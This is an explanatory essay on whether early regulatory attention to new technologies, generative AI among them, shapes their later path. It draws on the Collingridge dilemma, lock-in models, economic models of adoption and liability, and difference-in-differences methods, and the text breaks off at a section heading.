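# Does early regulatory attention to a new technology change its later path?

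## What counts as early attention, and what could it change?

Early regulatory attention means dedicated study, testing, agreements or rules by public bodies before a technology is widely used. It need not restrict anything. It might change the technology's path, meaning how its design, its harms, the institutions that govern it, and the speed and place of its development change over time. Some governments give a new technology this attention and others wait, and scholars of technology policy disagree about whether the choice matters in the long run.

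Social media sites had operated for about twenty years when Germany passed a law in 2017 requiring large ones to remove illegal posts. Within a year of the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, China had issued rules for generative artificial intelligence (AI), which produces text, images or code on request, and Britain had opened an AI testing institute.

Both sides of the debate about AI regulation cite the internet. Those who favour light regulation credit American policies of the 1990s, which shielded the internet from regulation, with the growth of electronic commerce. Those who favour precaution blame the same restraint towards social media platforms for a mental health crisis and damage to democracy. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes both views. Neither settles much on its own, because nobody observed what would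 have happened under different policies.

### Five forms of attention

The mildest form of early attention is an expert inquiry, in which a government asks a group of people to study a technology and write a non-binding report. The US National Science and Technology Council did this for AI in 2016. The European Union later convened a High-Level Expert Group of 52 members, which in 2020 published a checklist that companies could use to assess themselves.

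An evaluation body is a public organisation that tests a technology's capabilities and risks, and may have the power to block it. Unlike a committee of inquiry, it examines the product itself and can test each new version. One way it can get access is through a pre-deployment agreement, a usually voluntary arrangement in which a developer lets a public body test a product before release.

Under pre-market approval, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed it, so the company must produce evidence before the first sale instead of the regulator having to prove harm afterwards. Most countries treat new medicines this way. The last form is a ban or binding statute, which forbids a technology or some uses of it, or places legal duties on those who make or use it. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain practices and sets obligations for systems that it classes as high-risk.

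Regulators can therefore pay attention to a technology without restricting it. An inquiry or an evaluation body without blocking power leaves companies free to proceed as planned. Even a statute may have a purpose other than restriction. Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm point out in *How the State Built This AI Moment* (2023), an essay in The New Atlantis, that the draft AI Act's main stated aim was for people to feel confident in using AI and for businesses to develop it. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI in physical form, distinguishes between visibility, which means a state can see what firms are deploying, and compliance, which means it can make them follow rules. A state needs both, and inquiry and testing provide visibility.

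More attention may even mean less restriction. The advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch complained in 2019 that companies join ethical debates in order to put off legislation, and at least 26 members of the EU's expert group had ties to large technology firms. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015), in *CRISPR Democracy*, make a similar point about the American biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. For many of them, showing that scientists could regulate themselves was a way to head off legislation. (The Asilomar meeting is not itself early regulatory attention, since scientists ran it.)

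A technology can also be restricted without dedicated attention. Italy's data protection authority, which enforces privacy law in general, blocked ChatGPT soon after its release. A country with no AI statute still has courts, consumer law and sector regulators. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book by Maas on global AI governance, makes the related point that AI mostly transforms activities that already fall under some existing jurisdiction. Not all governments can choose freely among the five forms. In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech and so limits formal rules for social media. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, uses this limit as part of its case for "soft law" (informal guidance that agencies revise as they go).

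### How early is early?

The simplest measure of how early regulatory attention comes is the number of years since the technology's first commercial use. A second measure, the share of people who already use the technology, is a better indicator of how hard it would be to change. A third is whether an organised industry exists yet, with money and lobbyists to defend its products.

The table applies the first measure to seven technologies. Each oversight date is the year the named country adopted a law or created a standing public body specific to the technology; another country may have moved sooner. These laws and bodies are the Air Commerce Act, the Pure Food and Drug Act, the Atomic Energy Act, the National Institutes of Health's advisory committee on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms), Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, Germany's Network Enforcement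 Act and China's interim measures on generative AI services.

| Technology | First use | First dedicated oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1903 (flight); 1914 (scheduled passenger service) | 1926 (United States) |
| Medicines | Antiquity | 1906 (United States) |
| Nuclear power | 1957 (United States) | 1946 (United States) |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 (laboratory) | 1974 (United States) |
| In vitro fertilisation | 1978 | 1990 (United Kingdom) |
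| Social media | 1997 | 2017 (Germany) |
| Generative AI | 2022 (ChatGPT) | 2023 (China) |

Measured by time alone, generative AI received regulatory attention almost immediately. Measured by how many people were using it, attention came late. Carvão and colleagues cite research which found that the rollout of generative AI outpaced policy, and that many risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely. Attention was also late relative to the industry's development, since some of the world's largest companies were already selling AI and a senior vice president of Google co-chaired the US government's National AI Advisory Committee. Officials also disagree about what counts as early. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US AI Action Plan of 2025 warned against smothering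 AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". The European Commission had proposed its AI Act four years before that, and before ChatGPT existed. Although the proposal was early, its first draft left out general-purpose AI, the kind of system that ChatGPT made famous.

In vitro fertilisation shows the reverse pattern. Parliament legislated twelve years after the first birth, but the treatment was still uncommon and no large industry had grown up around it.

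Engineers also measure a technology's maturity by Technology Readiness Levels, a scale that runs from a basic principle to a system proven in operation. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (De Jong, 2025) builds on this scale to match questions to stages of development, so an inquiry can come too early as well as too late. De Jong argues that while a technology is immature, it makes more sense to examine what people promise about it, and who is promising, than to assess consequences nobody can yet describe. Her example is quantum computing, where it remains unclear whether the most ambitious machines will work at all.

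The same gap in years also means different things for different technologies. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. They differ in whether they depend on physical materials that a state can monitor, whether public or private bodies mainly use them, and how far people agree about the danger. A regulator who is ten years late to nuclear reactors, which need uranium and a site, faces a different job from one who is ten years late to social media companies, which need neither.

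### What attention could change

The first effect to look for is on a technology's design, such as whether petrol contains lead or whether a reactor has several independent safety systems. The speed and location of development are linked, because a rule that slows a technology in one country may move it to another. Carvão and colleagues note that firms under heavy regulation sometimes shift activity to jurisdictions with looser rules, or design around the rules in ways that keep the risk but make it harder to detect.

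Harm is the outcome people care about most, but it is easy to misjudge how much regulation reduced it. Eguiluz and colleagues argue for regulation from two histories. The drug thalidomide left more than 10,000 babies with severe physical abnormalities, after which the United States required rigorous clinical trials. In aviation, a passenger in the United States or Canada in 1959 faced a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure; the figure for the United States or EU in recent years is about 1 in 29 million. They credit this more than thousandfold fall to successive safety rules and international protocols. But engines, navigation and weather forecasting also improved over those decades, and the two figures don't show how much of the fall came from regulation. Thalidomide is better evidence that a missing rule can lead to harm than that early rules are generally beneficial.

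Harm also includes the damage done by a false alarm, when a restriction is meant to prevent a harm that turns out not to exist. For example, patients who go without a useful drug are harmed, though they are harder to count than those harmed by a bad one. *Architecture Without an Architect* cites early attempts to regulate online activity as examples of overreach.

The fourth outcome, governing institutions, covers the agencies, committees and habits of thought that early attention leaves behind. These can outlast the reason for them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that early interventions can set a system on a course that later regulation struggles to correct. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha see something like this in genetic engineering, where the scientists at Asilomar defined the risk as escape from the laboratory and left the deliberate release of modified organisms off the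 agenda. In their account, the later fights over genetically modified crops reopened the question of deliberate release.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the problem of timing its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know that it does or will do harm and are able to change it. Early on, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know of the harm, change has become slow and expensive.

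His example was the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog, lead in petrol or the reshaping of social life. Decades later the effects were plain, but the car was everywhere. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, puts the argument into logical form. People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences or by reacting to them as they unfold. Prediction fails because it is unreliable, and reaction fails because the technology has become rigid, so control fails. The argument is valid, and the dispute is over whether prediction and reaction fail as completely as it requires.

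A technology becomes hard to change, or entrenched in Collingridge's term, when other things come to depend on it. Roads, suburbs and oil refineries adapt to the car, so changing the car means changing them too. Economists call something similar lock-in, where an early choice persists because switching has become too costly, even if an alternative would be better. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes a further mechanism from Collingridge's book, the "hedging circle". Energy planners forecast high demand to be on the safe side and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand rises as forecast. Because planners consider a shortage worse than a surplus, building another power station seems the cautious choice every time.

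Collingridge also proposed a remedy, which people who cite the dilemma often leave out. He thought people make early decisions in ignorance, when nobody can even list the possible outcomes, so he gave up on prediction and preferred decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if a mistake can be found quickly and cheaply, costs little while it lasts, and can be fixed quickly and cheaply. In practice, this favours many small units over a few huge ones, low fixed costs, and maintaining several rival designs at once. The warning signs are long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, which he found in nuclear power, high-rise housing built from prefabricated systems, and the US space shuttle. This approach is attractive to regulators because they can look for these signs in the design itself, without forecasting its effects.

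Croy doubts that this remedy avoids the need for prediction. Correctability costs money, and a developer has to decide how much of it to buy. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody knew that exhaust fumes would matter. The mistakes might also prove trivial, and when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route can be reasonable. He would settle for keeping some correctable options among those under development. De Jong adds that flexible design takes foresight about what will need changing, and that some harms can't be corrected. For example, a large quantum computer might break existing encryption by working exactly as its builders intended. A weaker version of the remedy survives these objections. When two designs serve the same purpose at similar cost, the one that people can repair faster is the better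 bet.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests the dilemma against several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds the extreme version false. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Chemists understood many pollutants before any given factory existed, so regulators had the knowledge they needed, and even when they acted late, as with car emissions, they caught up. The article adds that this counts as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without irreversible harm. The risks of nuclear power and aviation were easier to control than to understand. Serious accidents are rare and have complex causes, but regulators could rely on a limited number of sites or standard designs, competent operators and several layers of safety. The hard cases are newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people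 and societies respond, and capabilities too broad to define well. Social media belongs in the second group, and generative AI plausibly belongs in the second and third.

The dilemma is worst for bans and approval rules, which regulators must justify before they have the evidence to do so. Inquiry and testing are easy to reverse, and regulators can use them to look for that evidence while the technology can still be changed easily. Laboratory tests can reveal a toxic ingredient or a cracked part before release, but much of the harm from a social network appears only once a great many people use it. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha observe that internet users of the 1990s could not have foreseen the trouble with a permanent public record of their lives, and that Europe's "right to be forgotten" came only after some twenty years of rising traffic.

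*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests two further ways out. Regulators can keep rules agile enough to follow what people learn, or try as early as possible to predict the futures that different rules would produce. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* leans towards agility and recommends that policymakers build revision and rollback into a policy from the start. This is harder than it sounds because few legislatures find it easy to repeal what they have just passed.

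### Does the law really lag?

All of this assumes that a technology appears and a government then decides when to respond. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and two colleagues edited a book on what they call the pacing problem, which ASU News' *Professors co-edit book about lag between technology development, oversight* describes as a growing gap between the pace of science and technology and the response of legal and ethical oversight. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, calls this the law-lag narrative and argues that law was there all along. She writes in *Serviceable Truths* (2015) that law shapes its interactions with science and technology as much as they shape it. In *Law, Science, and Technology*, she lists some of the means, such as rules of evidence, of invention and ownership, and of acceptable risk. The University of Oxford's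 summary of its 2025–26 Clarendon Law Lectures rejects the idea that law follows technology on the same grounds.

Doezema and Frahm apply the argument to AI. From at least 2017, Canada, France, Germany and others published strategies to speed AI from research into use, and Britain gave tax breaks to companies in the field. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. They conclude that ChatGPT is the offspring of government policy. That goes further than their evidence, which shows that governments wanted AI and paid for some of it while private investment was also growing fast. ChatGPT might have appeared without them. It is easier to accept the more modest claim, which Carvão and colleagues draw from older research, that public funding and procurement often shape the direction of a technology long before anyone can sell it.

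Even the modest claim changes the comparison, because a government that "waits" may be paying for the research, granting the patents and limiting the companies' liability. A country without early scrutiny can therefore still have early policy. A state can also fund a technology for years without asking what harm it might do, and that funding gives it a stake in the technology being judged safe. Nuclear power has the earliest oversight in the table, starting eleven years before the first American commercial-scale plant. But the US government had built the bomb before that oversight began, and in 1954 Congress made a single commission responsible for both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power.

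## Why might the timing of attention matter?

The Collingridge dilemma is that regulators know little about a technology's effects while it is new, and by the time they know more, the technology is expensive to change. How much timing matters depends on how fast that expense rises and on whether early study can supply the missing knowledge.

### Increasing returns

Many technologies become more valuable as more people use them. Manufacturers learn from experience and build better versions, and a shared standard is worth more when others share it. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of track gauge: a gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of its connecting lines use it. Economists call this pattern increasing returns. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed that it can lock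 an economy into a technology that is not the best available.

His model, which he had set out earlier in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), has two new technologies, A and B, and two types of user, R and S, in equal numbers. Users arrive one at a time in random order. Each has a worn-out machine to replace, picks whichever technology pays more at that moment, and keeps it. Suppose that a type R user gets 10 plus the number of existing A users from choosing A, and 8 plus the number of existing B users from choosing B. For type S the 10 and the 8 are reversed. (The numbers are invented, but the structure is Arthur's.)

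At first R users choose A and S users choose B. But to an S user, A is worth 8 plus its number of users and B is worth 10 plus its number of users, so each new S user chooses A once it leads by more than 2 users. If A has five users and B has two, the next S user gets 13 from A and 12 from B, and chooses A. R users already preferred A, and each new user widens its lead, so everyone chooses A from then on. Likewise, everyone chooses B once it leads by more than 2.

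The market can settle on a winner very early. There is a one in four chance that the first three users are all of the same type, which is enough to settle it, and on average the market settles after nine users. Knowing what people want isn't enough to predict the winner, because the outcome depends on the order in which they happen to arrive.

In this example neither technology is better overall, so little is lost whichever wins. Arthur points out that the result can be wasteful when the two improve at different rates. Suppose that each user of B adds 2 to its value instead of 1. Three R users in a row still settle the market for A, because the next S user gets 11 from A and only 10 from B. After a hundred users, each choosing the better option at the time, A is worth 110 to an R user, but B would be worth 208 if the same hundred people had chosen it.

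In the model, a policy's effect also depends on when it starts. Suppose a government pays every user of B a subsidy of 1 from the start. S users now stay with B until A leads by more than 3, R users move to B once it leads by more than 1, and B's chance of winning rises from a half to two thirds. The same subsidy changes nobody's choice if it starts when A already leads by 10, because an S user would then need more than 8 to choose B. The subsidy needed rises by one with each new user of A.

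When a small push can decide which technology wins, the government cannot tell from the market which one deserves it. Arthur suggests that a public authority could pay people to explore promising but less popular alternatives, which would keep those alternatives available without picking a winner.

It is less clear how often lock-in does serious harm. Arthur's examples include the QWERTY keyboard, the narrow gauge of British railways, and the petrol car, which beat steam in the 1890s. He reports a claim that the rival Dvorak keyboard is 35% faster than QWERTY, and a 1970 NASA study that found a steam car engine could match a petrol engine on weight and fuel cost. But nobody spent decades improving the steam car, so its superiority is a conjecture, and Arthur advises caution about such engineering claims.

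Arthur's assumptions also make lock-in easier than it often is. Nobody in the model owns a technology. If a company owned B and expected it to be much better once it was popular, it could sell B cheaply at first and recover the loss from later customers. Users in the model also can't delay their choice or agree among themselves to switch. And he notes that if the gains from experience run out, both technologies can share the market, as two kinds of cotton-spinning machine did until the 1920s.

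These objections are strongest where the people harmed by the worse technology are also its buyers, since they will pay for something better. They are weaker where the harm falls on third parties, because a company can't easily profit by selling cleaner air to people who don't own cars. So even if markets usually replace inferior keyboards, they may not replace polluting technologies, and pollution is the sort of harm that regulators are there to deal with.

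Some technologies are also easier to steer early than others. *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (Rafols, van Zwanenberg and colleagues, 2009) contrasts fuel cells, which relatively few firms make for a well-defined purpose, with manufactured nanomaterials, which could go into thousands of products. One London researcher set out to improve solar cells, and what he learned about titanium dioxide led him to work on airport security sensors and light-emitting displays. The same substance passes from a chemical company to a maker of self-cleaning tiles, then to a builder, an estate agent and finally a household that drills into the tiles. Someone at each step makes a choice that could become hard to undo. Rafols and his colleagues conclude that early public consultation is worthwhile but not enough to direct such a technology, and that governments should also act close to the final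 user, for example through housing regulations or by buying renewable energy.

### Political lock-in

Even where society could change a technology at a reasonable cost, its makers may be able to block the change. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race. Officials do not know at first which rules are right, and they learn mainly by watching the industry as it grows. But growth also gives the industry political power, so by the time officials know what to do, they may no longer be able to do it. Late change is hard in this account because an organised group will fight it, whereas in the Collingridge dilemma it is hard because so much else depends on the technology.

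An industry's political power doesn't depend only on its commercial size. According to Callander, it depends on how many voters work in the industry and its supply chain, whether the public finds its message sympathetic, how much money it has, and whether its voters live where elections are decided. A rich industry with few employees may therefore have little political power for its size. His main example is the cryptocurrency industry, which used the high market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 American election cycle.

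Political power can affect the technology as well as the rules. The first firms in a market are also the first to have lobbyists, and they can press for standards that suit their approach. A newcomer with a different design risks being shut out, so it copies the incumbents, and nobody explores the alternatives. Callander thinks this is worse than lock-in through experience, because a technology that wins in Arthur's model at least improves as people use it, whereas a standard that exists to keep out competitors produces nothing useful.

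He offers two remedies. Legislators can put AI under an independent agency, either a new one or an existing one with clear authority, before companies are strong enough to seek out the most lenient regulator. They can also keep the firms with the most money separate from those with many employees and a popular message, so that these sources of political power stay apart. He accepts that the industry may capture the agency.

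This argument is plausible but largely untested. The cryptocurrency case shows that a new industry can buy influence, but it doesn't show that officials would have written better rules five years earlier. Governments have also succeeded after acting late. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, recalls that they forced a move away from leaded petrol and from the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, although the substitutes cost more at the time. Regulation also encouraged research that made the substitutes more practical. Petrol engines were harder to replace. Scientists had known for decades that they polluted more than electric ones, yet drivers have only recently begun to switch in large numbers. Late regulation seems to work better when a substitute fits into the existing machine.

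### What a test is worth

Neither kind of lock-in determines what a regulator should do early on, when the harm is still uncertain. Gathering information may be better than acting or waiting, and a simple example shows when.

Suppose there is a probability of 0.3 that a new product is harmful. Fixing the design now costs 5, while fixing it after the product is in wide use costs 60, including the harm done in the meantime. Fixing it now has a further cost if the product was harmless all along, because the fix then gives up a benefit worth 30 for nothing. (The figures are invented and could be in any unit.)

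If the regulator orders the fix at once, the expected cost is 5 + 0.7 × 30 = 26. If it waits, the expected cost is 0.3 × 60 = 18. Waiting is better, even though a late fix costs twelve times as much as an early one, because the product is probably harmless. Now suppose the regulator can first buy a test for 3 and order the fix only if the test finds harm.

| Policy | Cost if harmful (0.3) | Cost if harmless (0.7) | Expected cost |
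|---|---|---|---|
| Fix now | 5 | 35 | 26 |
| Wait | 60 | 0 | 18 |
| Perfect test, then decide | 8 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Test that finds half of harms | 35.5 (average) | 3 | 12.75 |

The perfect test is by far the cheapest option. Even the test that misses half of all harms is better than waiting, and with these numbers a test is worth buying if it catches more than about 18% of harms.

Tests are valuable here because change becomes expensive later. If the late fix cost less than 15, even the perfect test wouldn't be worth its price, and the regulator should wait. So the case for early testing depends on some lock-in, and is weak for a product that a company can recall or update in a day.

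The example also leaves out several possible problems, including false alarms. The imperfect test in the table misses harms but never flags a harmless product. A false alarm would mean a loss of 35, from the unnecessary fix and the lost benefit. If the test also flagged more than about 21% of harmless products, the regulator would be better off without it.

Someone must also act on a test's result. A perfect test whose warnings companies heed half the time is only as useful as a test that finds half of harms and is always heeded. For evaluation bodies that cannot block a product, part of their value therefore depends on whether developers listen.

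Clean results can also mislead. A product that passes the half-effective test still has a probability of about 0.18 of being harmful. If people take the pass as proof of safety and stop watching, a missed harm will go unnoticed for longer and cost more to fix. In this example, the test is worse than no test if false confidence raises the cost of the late fix from 60 to more than 95.

On the other hand, a test may do good without finding anything, because companies behave differently when they expect one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies that see how much effort a regulator puts into detection before they decide whether to take safety precautions. Skipping precautions gets a company to market faster. In the model, some companies are careful only when the regulator is good at catching those that aren't, and if the detection rate is high enough, the whole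 market moves to safe behaviour. When the risk is low and precautions slow companies down a lot, however, the same vigilance holds them back for little benefit. These results come from a mathematical model, not from observing real firms.

Regulators also need tests because companies may not volunteer what they know. Callander cites his own work with a co-author, in which firms know more than the government about the harm their product might do. Officials have difficulty getting this information from firms that hope to profit, and the difficulty grows with the number of competitors.

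### Delay or liability?

Economists have recently built formal models of when people should start using a risky new technology, and two of the best known reach opposite conclusions. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) concludes that it is best to adopt slowly. Gans's papers conclude that it is often best to adopt quickly and make companies pay for any harm they cause.

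Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The better the technology has become by then, the more damage it does. After a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

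Two other assumptions are important. First, society learns about the danger simply as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, and society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Second, the social planner is risk-neutral, so any caution in the result comes from the irreversibility, not from risk aversion.

In a simplified form of their equation, in which both technologies are equally suited to every sector, a sector should switch when

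N − O > p × k × s × [O/(r − g) + (d − 1) × N/(r − G)]

N and O are what the sector produces with the new and old technologies, so the left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. Here p is the probability that a disaster will ever come, k is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and s is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The brackets contain the value of the old output that a stuck sector loses for ever and the damage it goes on suffering, where d is damage as a multiple of output. Future amounts are discounted at a rate r, and the two technologies grow at rates g and G.

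In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average and leave half of the sectors stuck with the technology. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, every sector should be using the new one after about 40 years. When these numbers are put into the equation, the safest sector should wait about 18 years and the most dangerous about 43.

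In the same example with growth of 3.8%, full adoption took almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption here because damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and because most of the benefit then lies far in the future, so a few years' delay matters little by comparison. This result holds only if the damage from a disaster is larger than what the technology produces. If it is smaller, faster growth should bring faster adoption.

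Private companies adopt too early in this model because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about each one. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, which matters because the most dangerous use may be the most profitable. For example, disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but good for the platforms. A simpler alternative is to let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keep it out of high-risk ones until a set date. In the model, some rule of this kind always does better than no regulation.

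In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models learning differently. There are two new technologies, either of which may be harmful, and two periods. People can find out that a technology is harmful only by using it, and the more sectors use it, the more likely they are to find out. If half the sectors use it and no harm appears, a starting probability of harm of 0.3 falls to about 0.18, as it did after the half-effective test. If no one uses it, the probability stays at 0.3. Users can switch technologies freely in the second period.

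Gans then compares what a government can do once it knows one of the technologies is harmful. Banning research on it is the worst option, because people go on using the existing version. Banning its use is better, and a tax equal to the harm is at least as good as that ban. Making companies pay after the harm happens is at least as good as the tax.

Suppose that each successful round of research adds 10 to a technology's value and that the technology causes harm of 15. After one round its harm exceeds its value, but after two its value exceeds its harm by 5, and a ban loses that gain. A tax lets people use the improved version, but it applies only to the technology already known to be harmful, so it pushes users towards an alternative that may be just as bad. Liability makes companies consider the possible harm from both.

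Gans notes limits to this result. Companies can't pay more than they have, so liability is too weak when the harm is larger than the profit. He also assumes that both the maker and the user of a technology can be made to pay, but acknowledges that courts may not work that way. If the harm is so large that even an improved version isn't worth using, the case for a ban becomes stronger.

Another limit is that the model's bans come in the second period, after people have used the technology and seen signs of harm. The model compares ways of responding to early evidence, so it doesn't count against testing before release. Gans considers the possibility of finding harm in the laboratory and says it would strengthen the case for caution and for research to find harms first.

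The two approaches differ mainly in their assumptions about how people learn of a technology's dangers and whether they can stop using it. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that time alone reveals the danger and that mistakes are permanent, so delay does little harm and lets people learn. But if people learn of the danger only by using the technology, and can switch back, they learn nothing by waiting. In Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. Acemoglu and Lensman agree that different assumptions about learning could change their result, and suggest that trying a technology in a few sectors first might then be best.

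Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, read the theory as generally favouring liability over bans, and would restrict developers in advance only for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. They note that early lawmakers were bad at predicting which risks would matter. A 2018 California law covered undisclosed bots in sales and elections, and a 2019 Illinois law covered AI in video job interviews, but neither dealt with the risks that dominated debate by 2024. They also worry that a rule against large models could prevent the research that makes such models easier to control. These are good reasons not to write detailed prohibitions early, but weaker reasons not to test, and Bryan and Teodoridis say that a standing body like Britain's AI Safety Institute may help if people see it as fair.

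Political lock-in makes the choice between the two models harder. Gans's case for fast adoption is strongest when people can reverse it, but Callander argues that reversing it gets harder as the industry grows. A technology might therefore fit Gans's assumptions in its first few years and Acemoglu and Lensman's later. In that case, a government that wants to learn from a technology's use should decide beforehand who can stop that use and what evidence would justify stopping it.

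The most difficult technologies are those whose harms appear only in use and whose use is hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning. One answer is to try them in some schools first. But if a trial in a tenth of schools found only a tenth of harms, as in Gans's formula, it would fall below the 18% needed to make a test worthwhile in the example above. A well-designed trial can do better by comparing pupils who have the tool with similar pupils who don't, because average results may show a difference too small for any teacher to notice.

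## How can anyone tell whether early attention caused a difference?

Researchers can't assign early regulatory attention to some countries and not others, the way a school can try out a language model on some pupils first. They have to work with what governments chose to do and estimate what would have happened without the early attention (the counterfactual). Five things make this difficult: governments choose which technologies to examine, few cases exist, countries copy one another, people judge old warnings with hindsight, and prevented harms leave no record.

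### Why simple comparisons mislead

Governments tend to look first at the technologies that frighten them. As an invented example, suppose a dangerous technology kills 100 people a year without early attention and 60 with it, while a mild one kills 10 either way. If governments examine only the dangerous one early, a historian will find 60 deaths a year with early attention and 10 without. Early attention will look harmful, although it saved 40 lives a year. Economists call this problem selection. It can also make early attention look more effective than it was. A country whose public already distrusts a technology is more likely to act early, and its people may use the technology cautiously whatever the government does.

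Researchers could compare equally frightening technologies if there were many cases, but there are few important new technologies, and they differ in many ways. Nuclear power and social media differ in cost, materials, ownership and type of harm, as well as in how early they drew regulators' attention. Any of these differences could explain the result just as well as timing.

Hindsight can make warnings look more reliable than they were, because after a disaster historians can often find someone who predicted it. Suppose that experts warn about 90 of 100 new technologies, officials ignore every warning, and only five technologies, all among those 90, later cause great harm. Someone who studies only those five will find that officials ignored a correct warning each time. But the other 85 warnings were wrong, and the chance of great harm was about 5.6% for technologies that drew a warning,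 compared with 5% for all 100. To judge whether officials should have listened, a researcher has to count the false alarms too.

Prevented harms are even harder to count. If a government test leads a company to fix a fault before release, there are no victims to count and probably no news coverage. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, written for the research group AI Impacts, notes that regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes badly, but get little credit when things go well, and no one holds them to account for failing to approve something good. His example is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He thinks such trials might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, though this too is a guess about what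 would have happened.

### Comparing changes

Researchers can avoid part of the selection problem by comparing changes instead of levels. The standard method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a place with a policy to the change in a place without it. Suppose one country gives a technology early regulatory attention, another waits, and these are the injuries per 100,000 users in each.

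| Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted early | 20 | 8 | −12 |
| Waited | 24 | 15 | −9 |

Harm fell by 12 in the country with early regulatory attention. It also fell by 9 in the country that waited, perhaps because the technology improved everywhere. If the first country would have had the same fall of 9 without early attention, its harm would have ended at 11 instead of 8, so the estimated effect of early attention is a reduction of 3. Looking only at the first country would give an estimate of 12, and comparing only the two countries' later figures would give 7.

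This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that harm would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the policy. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that the countries may start at different levels, here 20 and 24, as long as whatever made one of them act doesn't also affect its trend. This condition may fail when a government acts after a scandal. If harm was unusually high in the year of the scandal, it would probably have fallen faster there than elsewhere even without a new rule, and the calculation would count that extra fall as an effect of the rule.

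Researchers usually check whether the two places were on similar paths in earlier years. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often miss real differences. They describe an alternative, which is to assume that the trends differ by no more after the policy than they ever did before it. If the largest earlier gap was 2, the reduction in the example lies between 1 and 5. If it was 4, the range runs from a reduction of 7 to an increase of 1, so early attention may have had no effect.

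The usual measures of statistical uncertainty can also perform badly unless there are many places with the policy and many without it. *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) presents a method for the extreme case of one place of each kind. It uses the gaps between the two places in earlier periods, when neither had the policy, to judge the gap that appears when the policy starts. If the yearly changes in two countries often differed by 3 before either government acted, a difference of 3 afterwards is weak evidence that the policy had an effect.

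These checks need data from earlier years, which is a problem when a government acts early. Before a technology is in wide use, injuries are close to zero everywhere, so there is hardly any earlier trend to examine. Difference-in-differences therefore suits late rules better than early ones. Researchers can sometimes use the record of an older product that the new one replaces, but then they have to assume that the two would have followed similar paths.

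Companies may also change their behaviour before a rule takes effect because they expect it. Suppose the early country's harm started at 20 only because companies had already begun to prepare, and would otherwise have been 22. The true reduction is then 5, and the estimate is too low by 2.

Comparing two countries can also mislead once the country that waited acts. Suppose that country A's rule cuts harm by a further 2 units every year, and that country B then adopts a rule that cuts harm by 1 unit in its first year. A researcher who uses A as the comparison will see harm fall by 1 unit less in B than in A, and conclude that B's rule increased harm by 1 unit, even though both rules reduced it. Older statistical methods make such comparisons automatically when countries act at different times, and Roth and colleagues note that the resulting estimate can have the opposite sign to the true effect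 in every country.

### When countries copy one another

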